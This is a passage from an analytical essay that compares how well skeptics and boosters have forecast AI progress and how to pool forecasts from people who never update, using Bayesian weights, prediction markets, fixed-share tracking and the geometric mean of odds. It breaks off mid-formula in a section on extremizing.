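Twenty-five of the 34 settled predictions set an earliest date, so they could fail only if the event happened before that date. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" beside every event would have been wrong only about those that have happened. Brooks's high success rate is therefore good evidence that the enthusiasts of 2018 were wrong about those technologies, but weak evidence that he knew when the events would happen.

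The events for which he gave both an earliest and a latest date are a better test. He predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and large language models became generally accepted as the next big thing in 2023. He also predicted that an American rocket would next carry people into orbit between 2019 and 2021, and SpaceX did this in 2020. But he expected a second company to do so by 2022, and Boeing's first crewed flight came in 2024. He expected regular tourist flights to the edge of space to begin between 2022 and 2026, but both companies that offer them have paused their flights. He also predicted that a major city would ban human-driven cars from a large area between 2027 and 2031, and now says the later date is in "grave danger".

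Brooks's clearest miss on the skeptical side was his prediction that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. By 2025 Waymo, Google's sister company, was serving five major cities, and Brooks says today's robotaxis feel like Uber or Lyft. He objects that the cars are not fully driverless, since remote staff can give them instructions and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. He calls such rulings "hemming and hawing", and makes them when something seems to have happened but not in the way that companies promised.

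The objection has some merit, because a service that needs remote staff costs more and can fail in ways a fully independent one would not. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo cars blocked junctions with dark traffic lights while they waited for human confirmation. But Brooks introduced the category seven years after he made the predictions, and he decides when to use it. A neutral grader would probably count the 2032 prediction as a miss and add a note about the remote staff.

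Brooks's other taxi predictions did better. He said that services would not reach ten major US cities before 2025 or 50 of the 100 biggest before 2028. Waymo expected to reach ten in 2026, and would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. For this prediction, Brooks relaxed his criterion by counting services that have remote operators. This was fair because it made his own prediction more likely to fail.

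Declaring a prediction correct early is more doubtful, because a prediction in mid-2026 that something won't happen before 2028 still has 18 months in which it could fail. The risk is tiny for Brooks's prediction that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, since their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. It is larger for his predictions that, before 2028, robots will not help elderly people with several physical tasks or carry parcels into houses. Brooks argues that no one has convincingly demonstrated either. He may well be right, but a rival would want to wait for the date, since many forecasters have recently underestimated AI.

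Self-grading can also produce inconsistencies. Brooks introduces his two early rulings on spaceflight by saying that events guarantee both predictions were correct, but he ends his discussion of one of them, regular tourist flights by 2026, by admitting that he was too optimistic. On that count, six of the seven early rulings went in his favour.

The list has little about the abilities of language models. The closest entry concerns a conversational agent that carries long-term context and "does not easily fall into recognizable and repeated patterns". Brooks expected no laboratory demonstration before 2023 and gave 2025 for deployed systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so both dates were too late if a grader finds it unrepetitive enough to count. Brooks says that he did not foresee that language models would be the next big thing, and that he was lucky with the date he predicted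 for it.

His success in predicting cars, robots and rockets may therefore not carry over to AI software. Brooks says he was estimating several different speeds, including those of research, hype and large-scale deployment, which people often confuse. His best predictions are about deployment, where physical products, regulators and customers cause delays. The tournament's superforecasters did worst on test scores, where nothing has to be manufactured or approved. An observer could reasonably trust a skeptic like Brooks on when robots will enter homes but give him much less weight on what models will be able to do.

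Brooks nearly predicted that Bitcoin would fall from around $13,000 to $200, but he left this out because he knew nothing about cryptocurrency prices. That was good judgement, but it means his success rate covers only subjects he chose. He has kept the dates he set in 2018 so that he can be held accountable for them, though his beliefs have changed since then, mostly by becoming even more skeptical. He now thinks that care robots are "much, much further away" than 2028 and that his dates for people on Mars were far too optimistic.

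In 2025 he added five predictions for the decade to 2036, which will be harder to grade than the old ones. He predicted, for example, that robots' usable dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" and that language models that can explain which data led to their outputs will be key to good deployments. Neither prediction includes a test that someone else could apply in 2036.

### Marcus and 2029

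Gary Marcus predicts that AGI will not arrive by 2029, and he repeated this when he published Kurzweil's correction. The prediction has not yet been resolved. Musk never answered Marcus's offers to bet on AGI. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor. According to IEEE Spectrum, it is on whether an AI will be able to pass as human by 2029.

Marcus and Kurzweil's opposite forecasts for 2029 are hard to test against each other because the two men use different definitions. Marcus uses his own list of criteria, while Kurzweil asks whether AI can do any cognitive task that an educated human can. A system could meet one definition and fail the other, and then both men would claim to be right. The phrase "by 2029" could also mean the beginning or the end of that year. Agreeing now on a single definition and a neutral judge would remove most of these problems.

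Skeptics and boosters would also need to state probabilities, because the outcome would be much stronger evidence for one side over the other if they had forecast 90% and 10% than if they had forecast 60% and 40%. An even-money bet doesn't help much, because it shows only that one side puts the probability above 50% and the other puts it below.

### Grading both camps in the same way

Forecasts by skeptics and boosters are easiest to compare when they have a date and a probability and someone other than the forecaster grades them. Few public forecasts about AI meet all these conditions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five of its 11 predictions by September 2026. Only the prediction of Olympiad gold was correct. The four incorrect predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write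 90% of code, join the workforce as agents, and become smarter than any human, each by a date that has passed.

The site selects the loudest predictions, and all five that have been settled were for fast progress. Its 20% success rate is therefore some evidence about loud boosters, but it can't be compared with any figure for skeptics. Judging only whether a prediction came true by its date also hides how late the event was. Todd found that when the heads of AI companies said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18 months. Such a forecaster would often be marked wrong, but would have been a better guide to the next two years than the tournament's superforecasters.

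In *AI 2027*, the boosters Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published a detailed scenario of AI systems taking over AI research during 2027, the year they considered most likely, although their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in the first year had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026 their preliminary figure was 75%. Progress was therefore slower than these boosters expected but faster than superforecasters expected.

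The people who wrote the scenario also graded it, so the same doubts apply as with Brooks. But they reported the lower of two possible averages as their main result, which is a good sign. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given them 75% at the first count.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, also wrote a year-by-year forecast in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) found that most of its technical claims had held up. Kokotajlo expected text predictors to become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents. Most of his claims about politics and culture did not hold up. Nardo warns that politics and the economy will increasingly decide how AI develops, so a good record on technology may be less useful in future.

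| Forecast | Dated | Gives probabilities | Who graded it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil on 2009 | Yes | No | Volunteers | 42% true or weakly true |
| Kurzweil on AI by 2029 | Yes | No | Nobody yet | Open |
| Brooks's 2018 list | Yes | No | Brooks | 34 of 53 settled, mostly hits |
| Marcus on no AGI by 2029 | Yes | No | Nobody yet | Open |
| *AI 2027*, first year | Yes | For some claims | Its own writers | 65% of the predicted pace, later 75% |
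| Superforecasters on AI, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Forecasting Research Institute | 9.7% on average for what occurred |
| Experts on AI, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Forecasting Research Institute | 24.6% on average for what occurred |

Only the tournament's participants meet all the conditions, and they are not famous for holding one view. The steadfast skeptics and boosters can't be scored without guessing what probabilities they had in mind. On present evidence, people who expected fast progress have been more accurate about what AI models can do, while those who expected slow progress have been more accurate about physical machines and their adoption.

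### Forecasters who moved in November 2026

Several forecasters announced large changes to their forecasts within days of each other in November 2026. Their reasons help show what the forecasters who did not update had either declined to count as evidence or already expected.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, regularly publishes its forecasts. Its milestones include an "automated coder", which would be worth more to a leading AI company than all its human software engineers, and a "superhuman AI researcher", which would be worth more than the best human research team.

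| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for the scenario, with later medians |
| Around the end of 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | That median moves to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Almost no change, slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down |

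AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the change in April, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports the near standstill in August. Someone who had said 2027 throughout would have agreed with the group at the start and the end. But in between, the group told readers that progress was running behind the scenario and then that it was catching up, which a constant forecast of 2027 would not have shown.

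Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the biggest single cause of the November change was a report by METR, which tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

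Such a surprise should change a forecaster's mind a lot. Suppose she is 80% confident in a model of AI progress that gives an observation a 4% chance, and 20% confident in a model of faster progress that gives it a 40% chance. After the observation, her confidence in the faster model should rise to 71%. To justify keeping the same forecast, a non-updater who saw the same report would need to have expected the result or to distrust the report.

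There is reason for some distrust of the 1.7 estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, as the 1.7 estimate assumes, that range implies an AI contribution of about 1.2 to 2.4 times. A true value of 1.2 would have been much less surprising than 1.7. The estimate also covers only one company. Lifland and colleagues tried several other methods, which gave dates from early 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman AI researcher, so their conclusion doesn't depend on one calculation, but it does depend heavily on recent trends continuing.

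Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, started out more cautious and changed his forecast more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He thinks AI could match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

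Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind most. Models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but they won Olympiad gold in 2025, and one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in the autumn of 2026. Patel argues that current models are better suited to AI research than to mathematics. Mathematicians value new concepts, and he accepts that models have produced few of them. AI companies mainly want methods that work when tested, so a model that tries many combinations of known ideas can be very useful to them. He also cites METR's report and Anthropic's figures showing that the share of the company's research and development work led by its model Claude rose from under 1% in February to over 26% in August.

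Patel kept the argument behind his earlier caution. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he has spent a year and a half arguing that models' weak learning abilities limit their productivity, and he still rejects the idea that today's systems can automate all office work. He changed his mind about whether those weaknesses would delay AI research. A skeptic can therefore change his forecast greatly while keeping most of his beliefs, so an unchanged argument doesn't prove that the forecast is unchanged.

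The AI Futures Project's change and Patel's are not independent signals. Both relied on METR's report, and Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for help researching and writing his essay. The announcements should therefore add little for an observer who had already taken METR's report into account, and more for one who learned of it from them. Patel's announcement is the more informative of the two because it went against a position he had defended in public, while the AI Futures Project had leaned towards early dates from the beginning.

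Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has stayed much closer to his earlier view. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median for full automation as 2040. Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leads to AI more competent than any human expert. His main doubt is whether better AI researchers could speed up progress enormously without more computing power or new data. He thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident that they could.

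By mid-2025 Erdil had recorded a podcast episode with Tamay Besiroglu, Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, whose title would put AGI at about 2055. The episode compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. If the title described Erdil's own median, he has since moved it 15 years earlier, to 2040, but podcast titles are imprecise and the two dates may refer to different milestones. Erdil shows that someone can hold a late date while giving a large probability to an early one. A survey that recorded only his 2040 date would class him as a skeptic and omit the 20% he gives to an early one.

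These announcements can't show how far a typical expert has moved, because people whose views stayed the same have little reason to publish an update. Measuring that requires questioning the same people repeatedly, which is the purpose of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The average change between its waves doesn't show who moved, because it is five points whether every expert moves by five or a fifth of them move by 25 and the rest don't move. To find the non-updaters, an observer needs each person's answers to an identically worded question and a record of who reread the question and chose to keep the same number.

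Erdil and Kokotajlo have at least made forecasts that can be checked. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio will be at least 2.5 in Kokotajlo's favour, and if it doesn't, at least 1.6 in Erdil's. They also disagree about 2027, when Kokotajlo expects superintelligence and Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

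## Can a group of people who never update produce a forecast that does?

An average that gives a fixed skeptic and a fixed booster equal weight never changes. But whoever combines their forecasts can change how much each person's count. If a person's forecasts count for more after they fit the results and for less after they don't, the combined forecast responds to events even though nobody in the group changes their position.

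### Moving the weights

The method treats each forecaster as a hypothesis about how often a certain kind of event happens. Her weight is the observer's probability that her hypothesis is the right one. When a question resolves, Bayes' rule gives the new weight:

new weight = old weight × probability she gave to what happened ÷ probability the pool gave to what happened

Suppose three people answer a series of similar questions, such as whether an AI model will pass a new test within a year of its release. One always says 5%, another always 20% and the third always 50%. They start with equal weights, so the pool (the weighted mean of their forecasts) starts at 25%.

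The first question resolves yes. Multiplying the weights by 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50 and dividing by 0.25 gives 0.07, 0.27 and 0.67, so the pool's next forecast is 39%. A second yes raises it to 46%. A no multiplies the weights by 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50 instead, and a run of them brings the forecast back down.

| Answers so far | Weight of the 5% forecaster | Weight of the 20% forecaster | Weight of the 50% forecaster | Pool |
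|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 1 yes | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 39% |
| 2 yes | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 46% |
| 2 yes, 3 no | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 37% |
| 2 yes, 8 no | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 2 yes, 18 no | 0.58 | 0.42 | Under 0.01 | 11% |

The pooled forecast depends on the number of yes and no answers, not their order. The first yes moved it by 14 points, but a first no would have moved it by only five, because the three people's probabilities for yes differ by a much larger ratio than their probabilities for no.

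If forecasters start with equal weight, the logarithm of each forecaster's weight is their running log score plus a constant that is the same for everyone. After two yeses, the 50% forecaster's total log score is −1.39 and the 5% forecaster's is −5.99. The gap of 4.61 is the natural logarithm of 100, so the 50% forecaster has 100 times the weight of the 5% forecaster.

Moving the weights doesn't always help, because with only a few results they partly reflect luck. After two yeses followed by eight noes, a frozen forecast of 25% has a total log score of −5.07 and the reweighted pool has −5.77 (higher is better). The frozen forecast was close to the 20% of questions that resolved yes, while the pool rose to 46% after the two yeses and then had to come back down. After ten more noes the pool is ahead, at −7.47 against −7.95.

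### How quickly the evidence builds up

Suppose a skeptic forecasts 5% on every question and a booster forecasts 40%. A yes is eight times as probable under the booster's forecast, and a no is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, times as probable under the skeptic's. One yes therefore offsets the evidence from between four and five noes.

If 40% is right, each question adds an average of 0.56 (0.4 × ln 8 − 0.6 × ln 1.58) to the logarithm of the booster's odds. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about six independent questions. If 5% is right, each question adds an average of 0.33 to the logarithm of the skeptic's odds, and reaching 20 to 1 takes about nine.

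These are averages, and a single run can differ a lot. If 40% is right, six questions include at least three yeses only 46% of the time. Two yeses give the booster odds of only 10 to 1, and one yes or none, which happens 23% of the time, leaves the skeptic at least slightly ahead. Forecasters whose probabilities are closer together also take many more questions to tell apart. If the skeptic said 20% instead of 5%, it would take about 29 questions to reach 20 to 1 in favour of a booster who was right.

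All of this assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose ten questions about AI capabilities all depend on whether one trend continues, and all ten resolve no. Counted separately, they give the skeptic odds of about 99 to 1. If the ten answers were certain to match, they count as one result, and the odds should be 1.58 to 1. The four AI questions in the persuasion tournament had the same problem. An observer who thinks that ten related questions are worth two independent ones can divide everyone's total log score by five before calculating the weights. It then takes 30 related questions to provide as much evidence as six independent ones.

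### A market of stubborn traders

A prediction market can produce the same weights without anyone calculating them. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price works as a probability. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study traders who follow the Kelly rule, betting the share of their money that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. A trader who believes the probability is *p* when the price is *m* spends (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of her money on yes if *p* is above *m*, and (*m* − *p*)/*m* on no if *p* is below *m*.

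The three forecasters above could each bring $100 to such a market. The price settles at 25 cents, the average of their beliefs. At that price, the 50% believer bets a third of his money on yes, the 20% believer bets $20 on no, and the 5% believer bets $80 on no. If the event happens, they end up with $200, $80 and $20, so their shares of the money equal the weights of 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. The price for the next question is the average of their beliefs weighted by their money, or 39 cents.

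Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The price is always the wealth-weighted average of beliefs, and each result redistributes the money according to Bayes' rule. They also simulated 100 traders who started with equal money and held fixed beliefs spread at random between 0 and 100%. The event had a 50% chance of happening in each of 150 rounds. The price moved only because money changed hands, and it closely tracked how often the event had happened so far. In one run the event happened in ten of the first 15 rounds, and by then the richest traders were those who believed the chance was about two thirds.

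Many real traders bet less than the Kelly rule recommends, partly in case their forecasts are wrong. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that betting a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount is equivalent to betting the full amount on a forecast between one's own and the market price. When all 100 simulated traders bet a fifth of the Kelly amount, recent results affected the price more than old ones. The price behaved as if each result's weight fell by 4% every round, halving after about 17 rounds.

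The result doesn't hold for every kind of trader. An accurate forecaster who bets too little or too much may lose influence to a less accurate one who bets well. A skeptic or booster who refuses to bet has no influence on the price.

### A guarantee for any sequence of results

Computer scientists developed similar methods while studying a problem they call prediction with expert advice. A program receives forecasts from several "experts", which can be people or other programs, and has to make its own forecast before each result is revealed. It starts with no information about which experts are good.

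*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) begins with experts who answer only yes or no. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and the program predicts whichever answer has more total weight. When the program is wrong, it multiplies the weight of every expert who was also wrong by a fixed number below 1. If that number is zero, those experts are eliminated, and eventually there may be none left. With a number such as one half, they stay in the group with less weight.

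Halving the weights limits how many mistakes the program can make. Whenever the program is wrong, the experts who were wrong hold at least half of the total weight, so halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. An expert who has made *m* mistakes still has a weight of at least (1/2)^*m*, so the total can't fall below that. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes three mistakes, the program makes at most 16 mistakes, however the questions turn out.

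Probability forecasts allow a much tighter limit. Log loss is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. If the program uses Bayesian weights, its total log loss is at most ln *N* higher than that of the best of *N* experts. This is because the pool's probability for a whole series of results is the average of its members' probabilities for that series. In the three-person example, the pool gave two yeses in a row a probability of 0.25 × 0.39, or 0.0975. The members gave 0.0025, 0.04 and 0.25, which also average 0.0975. The average of three probabilities is at least a third of the largest, so the pool's total log loss is at most ln 3, or 1.10, higher than the best member's.

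The total margin doesn't grow with the number of questions, so for three forecasters it averages at most 0.11 per question over ten questions and 0.011 over a hundred. Its upper limit grows slowly with group size, reaching 6.9 in total for a thousand people. Adding one more person to an equally weighted group of ten raises the limit by less than 0.1, so an organiser risks little by including a forecaster who may be a crank.

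Vladimir Vovk's aggregating algorithm generalizes this approach to other ways of scoring forecasts. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) notes that the algorithm reduces to Bayesian weights when the score is log loss. For the doubled Brier score, *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (Vovk and Zhdanov, 2007) proves the same margin of ln *N* and shows that no method can guarantee a smaller one. The method multiplies each expert's weight by *e* raised to minus that expert's loss, then combines the forecasts by a rule slightly more complicated than a weighted mean.

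Vovk and Zhdanov tested the weighting on 6,473 English football matches, using the odds of eight bookmakers as forecasts, and on 10,087 tennis matches with four bookmakers. The combined forecast's total loss stayed close to that of the best bookmaker, though the best one kept changing and some were poor. For the football matches, the combined loss is guaranteed to exceed the best bookmaker's by no more than 2.08 in total, or about 0.0003 per match. Bookmakers respond to news, so the test doesn't show how the weighting performs with forecasters who never update.

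### When the world changes

The guarantee compares the pool with the forecaster who has the best total record, but that forecaster may no longer be the best. In *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) show how long the weights can lag. They used two models to predict each character of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, one from the preceding character and the other from the preceding two. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters because it had less to learn, and the other predicted better after that. But the Bayesian weights favored the simpler model until about character 310,000, when the other model's total record caught up.

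AI forecasting could have the same problem after a long period of slow progress. Suppose the 5% skeptic and the 40% booster start with equal weights and 20 questions in a row resolve no. The skeptic then has about 9,800 times the booster's weight. If progress speeds up and every question after that resolves yes, the booster's weight doesn't exceed the skeptic's until the fifth yes.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed a remedy that they call fixed share. After each update, every forecaster gives up a small part of her weight, and the program divides what it has collected among the whole group. In the version that shares it equally among everyone, the rule is:

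next weight = (1 − *s*) × updated weight + *s*/*N*

Here *s* is the fraction shared and *N* is the number of forecasters. The table compares ordinary Bayesian weights with fixed share at *s* = 10%.

| Results | Booster's weight, ordinary | Pool, ordinary | Booster's weight, fixed share | Pool, fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 noes | 0.01% | 5% | 12% | 9% |
| Then 1 yes | 0.1% | 5% | 53% | 23% |
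| Then 2 yeses | 0.6% | 5% | 86% | 35% |
| Then 4 yeses | 29% | 15% | 94% | 38% |
| Then 5 yeses | 77% | 32% | 94% | 38% |

Fixed share keeps some weight on people who are doing badly, so its total log loss over the 20 noes is 2.4, compared with 1.7 for the ordinary weights. Over the next five questions, its log loss is 6.8, compared with 13.5 for the ordinary weights. It also restores some weight to anyone who said 0% to something that happened, whose weight would otherwise stay at zero.

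*Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) explains fixed share as a compromise between sharing nothing, which gives the ordinary Bayesian weights, and sharing everything, which keeps the weights fixed. Any amount of sharing in between is Bayes' rule for a world in which the best forecaster has some chance of changing after each question, so an organiser has to judge how often that happens.

In *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) simulated 20,000 experts, with the best one changing every 200 rounds. The ordinary weights found the first good expert and then "got stuck" with it, whereas fixed share lost some accuracy after each change and then caught up. Bousquet and Warmuth also tried redistributing the shared weight in proportion to the weight each expert had held in the past. This recovered faster when a formerly good expert became good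 again, so it might suit a field where skeptics and boosters take turns being right.

The same fragility appears in markets. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) shows that a Bayesian investor can fall behind at a steady rate after a single change in how often events happen. The paper proposes a small adjustment to Bayes' rule that stops any hypothesis's weight from getting too close to zero. With this adjustment, the total loss stays below a constant if the event frequencies never change, and grows only with the logarithm of time if they do.

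### What the pool needs

In the long run, the pool does only about as well as its best member. Suppose the events happen 35% of the time and the group still consists of people who say 5%, 20% and 50%. The pool will eventually say 50%, because the 50% forecaster's log score at that rate is slightly better than the 20% forecaster's. The frozen average of 25% would score better from then on. Easley and colleagues prove a similar result for an investor who considers only wrong hypotheses. She falls steadily behind and eventually loses almost all her market share to any competitor who learns without assuming a list of hypotheses.

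An organiser can reduce this risk by recruiting people with a wide range of views, as in the market of 100 traders, or by adding a simple rule as an extra member. Laplace's rule, for example, adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the past outcomes, then uses the share of yeses as its forecast. If the rule is one of four members that start with equal weights, the pool's total log loss can exceed the rule's by at most ln 4, or about 1.39.

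Mixing forecasts can matter more than changing their weights. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, combined 21 statistical forecasts of hard-drive failures over 34 quarters. The table gives each method's total log score relative to the best single model.

| Method | Total log score compared with the best model |
|---|---|
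| Following whichever model had the best record so far | −58 |
| Ordinary Bayesian weights | −3 |
| Equal weights that never move | +402 |
| Fixed share, depending on the fraction shared | +394 to +420 |

The ordinary weights ended up about ln 21 behind the best model, as the theory predicts, because they concentrated on one model and lost the benefit of mixing. Equal weights did nearly as well as the best version of fixed share. But these models learned from new data themselves, so the pool could stay current without changing the weights. If none of the members update, an equally weighted pool doesn't update either.

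The questions must also resolve often enough to provide evidence. One distant question can still help if people state a probability for each year. Suppose three forecasters always give AGI a yearly chance of 1%, 5% and 20%, and start with equal weights. Each year without AGI multiplies their weights by 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80. After ten such years, the pool's yearly chance has fallen from 8.7% to 3.8%, although none of the three has changed their mind. Davidson's model of AI timelines uses the same kind of learning, but applies it to one person's uncertainty instead of the members of a group.

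Finally, the questions that set the weights must resemble the ones the observer cares about. Someone who forecasts AI test scores well should gain weight on the next test score, but much less on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, since accuracy on short-run questions in the persuasion tournament had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk.

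## How much weight should a non-updater get in a combined forecast?

Adjusting forecasters' weights after each outcome works only if there continue to be new outcomes. On long-run AI questions, an organiser may have to combine fixed forecasts decades before anyone knows who was right. She has to choose both the weight each forecaster gets and the formula for combining the forecasts.

### The mean and the geometric mean of the odds

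In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the skeptics ended with a median forecast of 0.12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the concerned group ended with 20%. The mean of the two is 10%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, which for two forecasts is the square root of the product of their odds. Here the odds are 0.0012 and 0.25, so the result is 0.0173, a probability of 1.7%, or about a sixth of the simple mean.

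The median, a third common rule, depends heavily on who is in the pool when forecasters split into two distant camps. The table assumes that every member of a camp gives that camp's median forecast.

| Pool | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three skeptics, one concerned | 5.1% | 0.12% | 0.45% |
| Equal numbers | 10% | 10% | 1.7% |
| One skeptic, three concerned | 15% | 20% | 6.2% |

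On most questions the choice matters much less. For forecasts of 20% and 60%, the mean is 40% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 38%. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) found no difference in accuracy between the two approaches on 136 Good Judgment questions. Replies to the essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* report that the geometric approach and the median beat the mean on Metaculus. Neither result covers questions where one camp's odds are 200 times the other's.

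The essay defends the mean for cases where one source is roughly right and nobody knows which. If the skeptics and the concerned group are equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is the average of 0.12% and 20%, or about 10%. An observer who gives the concerned group a 10% chance of being right should estimate 2.1%. The geometric mean, 1.7%, is equivalent to giving that group an 8% chance.

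Another advantage of the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether the forecasts are updated before or after they are combined. Suppose everyone agrees that a piece of news has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of catastrophe. Updating each forecast and then taking the geometric mean gives 8%, and so does updating the combined forecast of 1.7%. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 28% and combining first gives 36%. These results match only if the organiser also moves weight towards the concerned group, which had thought such news more likely.

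The geometric mean of the odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three people divide the future into three periods, and each gives a different period a 50% chance of being when human-level AI arrives and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of the odds gives every period 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives each period a third.

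Extreme forecasts can distort both the mean and the geometric mean. If one forecaster says 20% and a skeptic moves from 0.12% to one in a billion, the mean barely changes but the geometric mean falls from 1.7% to 0.0016%. A single high forecast, however, can distort the mean. In a reply to the essay, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, so the mean is 1 in 100, which is far too high. Another reply gives an example with the same numbers in which the tenth person is right because she alone looked up the answer. The organiser therefore has to look at the forecasters' reasons.

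The mean is easier to defend for the catastrophe question, because the two groups still disagreed about how the world works after their long debate, which resembles the case where one source is right. However, the groups get equal weight only because the organisers recruited 11 people for each side. An observer who uses the mean should instead weight each side by how likely she thinks it is to be right.

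### Does weighting by past accuracy help?

The Good Judgment Project gave more weight to forecasters with good records. In its last season, according to Atanasov and colleagues, the most accurate forecaster in an ordinary team poll counted about 16 times as much as the median one. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events. Prediction markets beat the simple mean of people's stated forecasts, but team forecasts beat the markets once the researchers discounted old forecasts, weighted people by past accuracy and made the combined forecast more extreme.

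Choosing better forecasters improved accuracy more than the formula did. In the last season, a simple average of 139 superforecasters had a 15% better Brier score than the full formula applied to 430 ordinary forecasters.

Some formulas penalise people for not updating. Martin multiplies an accuracy score by an update-frequency score, both running from 0.1 to 1. The most accurate person in the pool gets a weight of 0.1 if she has updated least, while someone halfway up both scales gets 0.30. This penalises staleness twice, because a stale forecast has usually already lowered the accuracy score. The extra penalty is reasonable when infrequent updating mostly means inattention, as it did in the tournament, but not for a skeptic or booster who is known to follow the news.

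Metaculus offers a long comparison of two pooled forecasts. Its Community Prediction is a median that favours recent forecasts. Its Metaculus Prediction also weighted people by past performance and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. The table, in which lower scores are better, combines figures from Metaculus, its analysis of AI questions and *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*.

| Questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
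|---|---|---|
| Resolved in 2021 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| All questions | 0.127 | 0.122 |
| AI, yes or no (64 questions) | 0.207 | 0.182 |
| AI, numbers and dates (88 questions) | 0.096 | 0.103 |

The last row uses a version of the Brier score for whole distributions. Weighting seems to have helped on yes-or-no questions about AI and slightly hurt on the others, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the push, and 64 questions is a small sample. Metaculus retired the weighted forecast in November 2024.

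*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* used Metaculus data to test the simpler idea of keeping only the five to 30 people with the best reputation scores. These small groups almost never beat the whole crowd, and dropping the people with the worst scores made the crowd slightly less accurate. According to the analysis, the likely causes are that weights estimated from a limited record are very noisy, and that forecasts a few excellent forecasters make on one afternoon go out of date while a crowd of 200 keeps updating.

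Superforecasters in the Good Judgment project had earned their place over a whole season and then worked in teams, which may explain why that result looks contradictory. The Metaculus reputation score also reflected how much people took part. For AI questions, a reasonable compromise is to count the best forecaster perhaps two or three times as much as a typical one. Justifying weights of 16 to 1 would take hundreds of resolved questions similar to the one being forecast, and no long-run AI question has them.

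### Pushing the pool away from 50%

Averages of probabilities tend to be too cautious. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why moving them towards 0 or 1 brings them closer to the truth. Forecasters call this extremizing. The usual formula turns a pooled probability *p* into

*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

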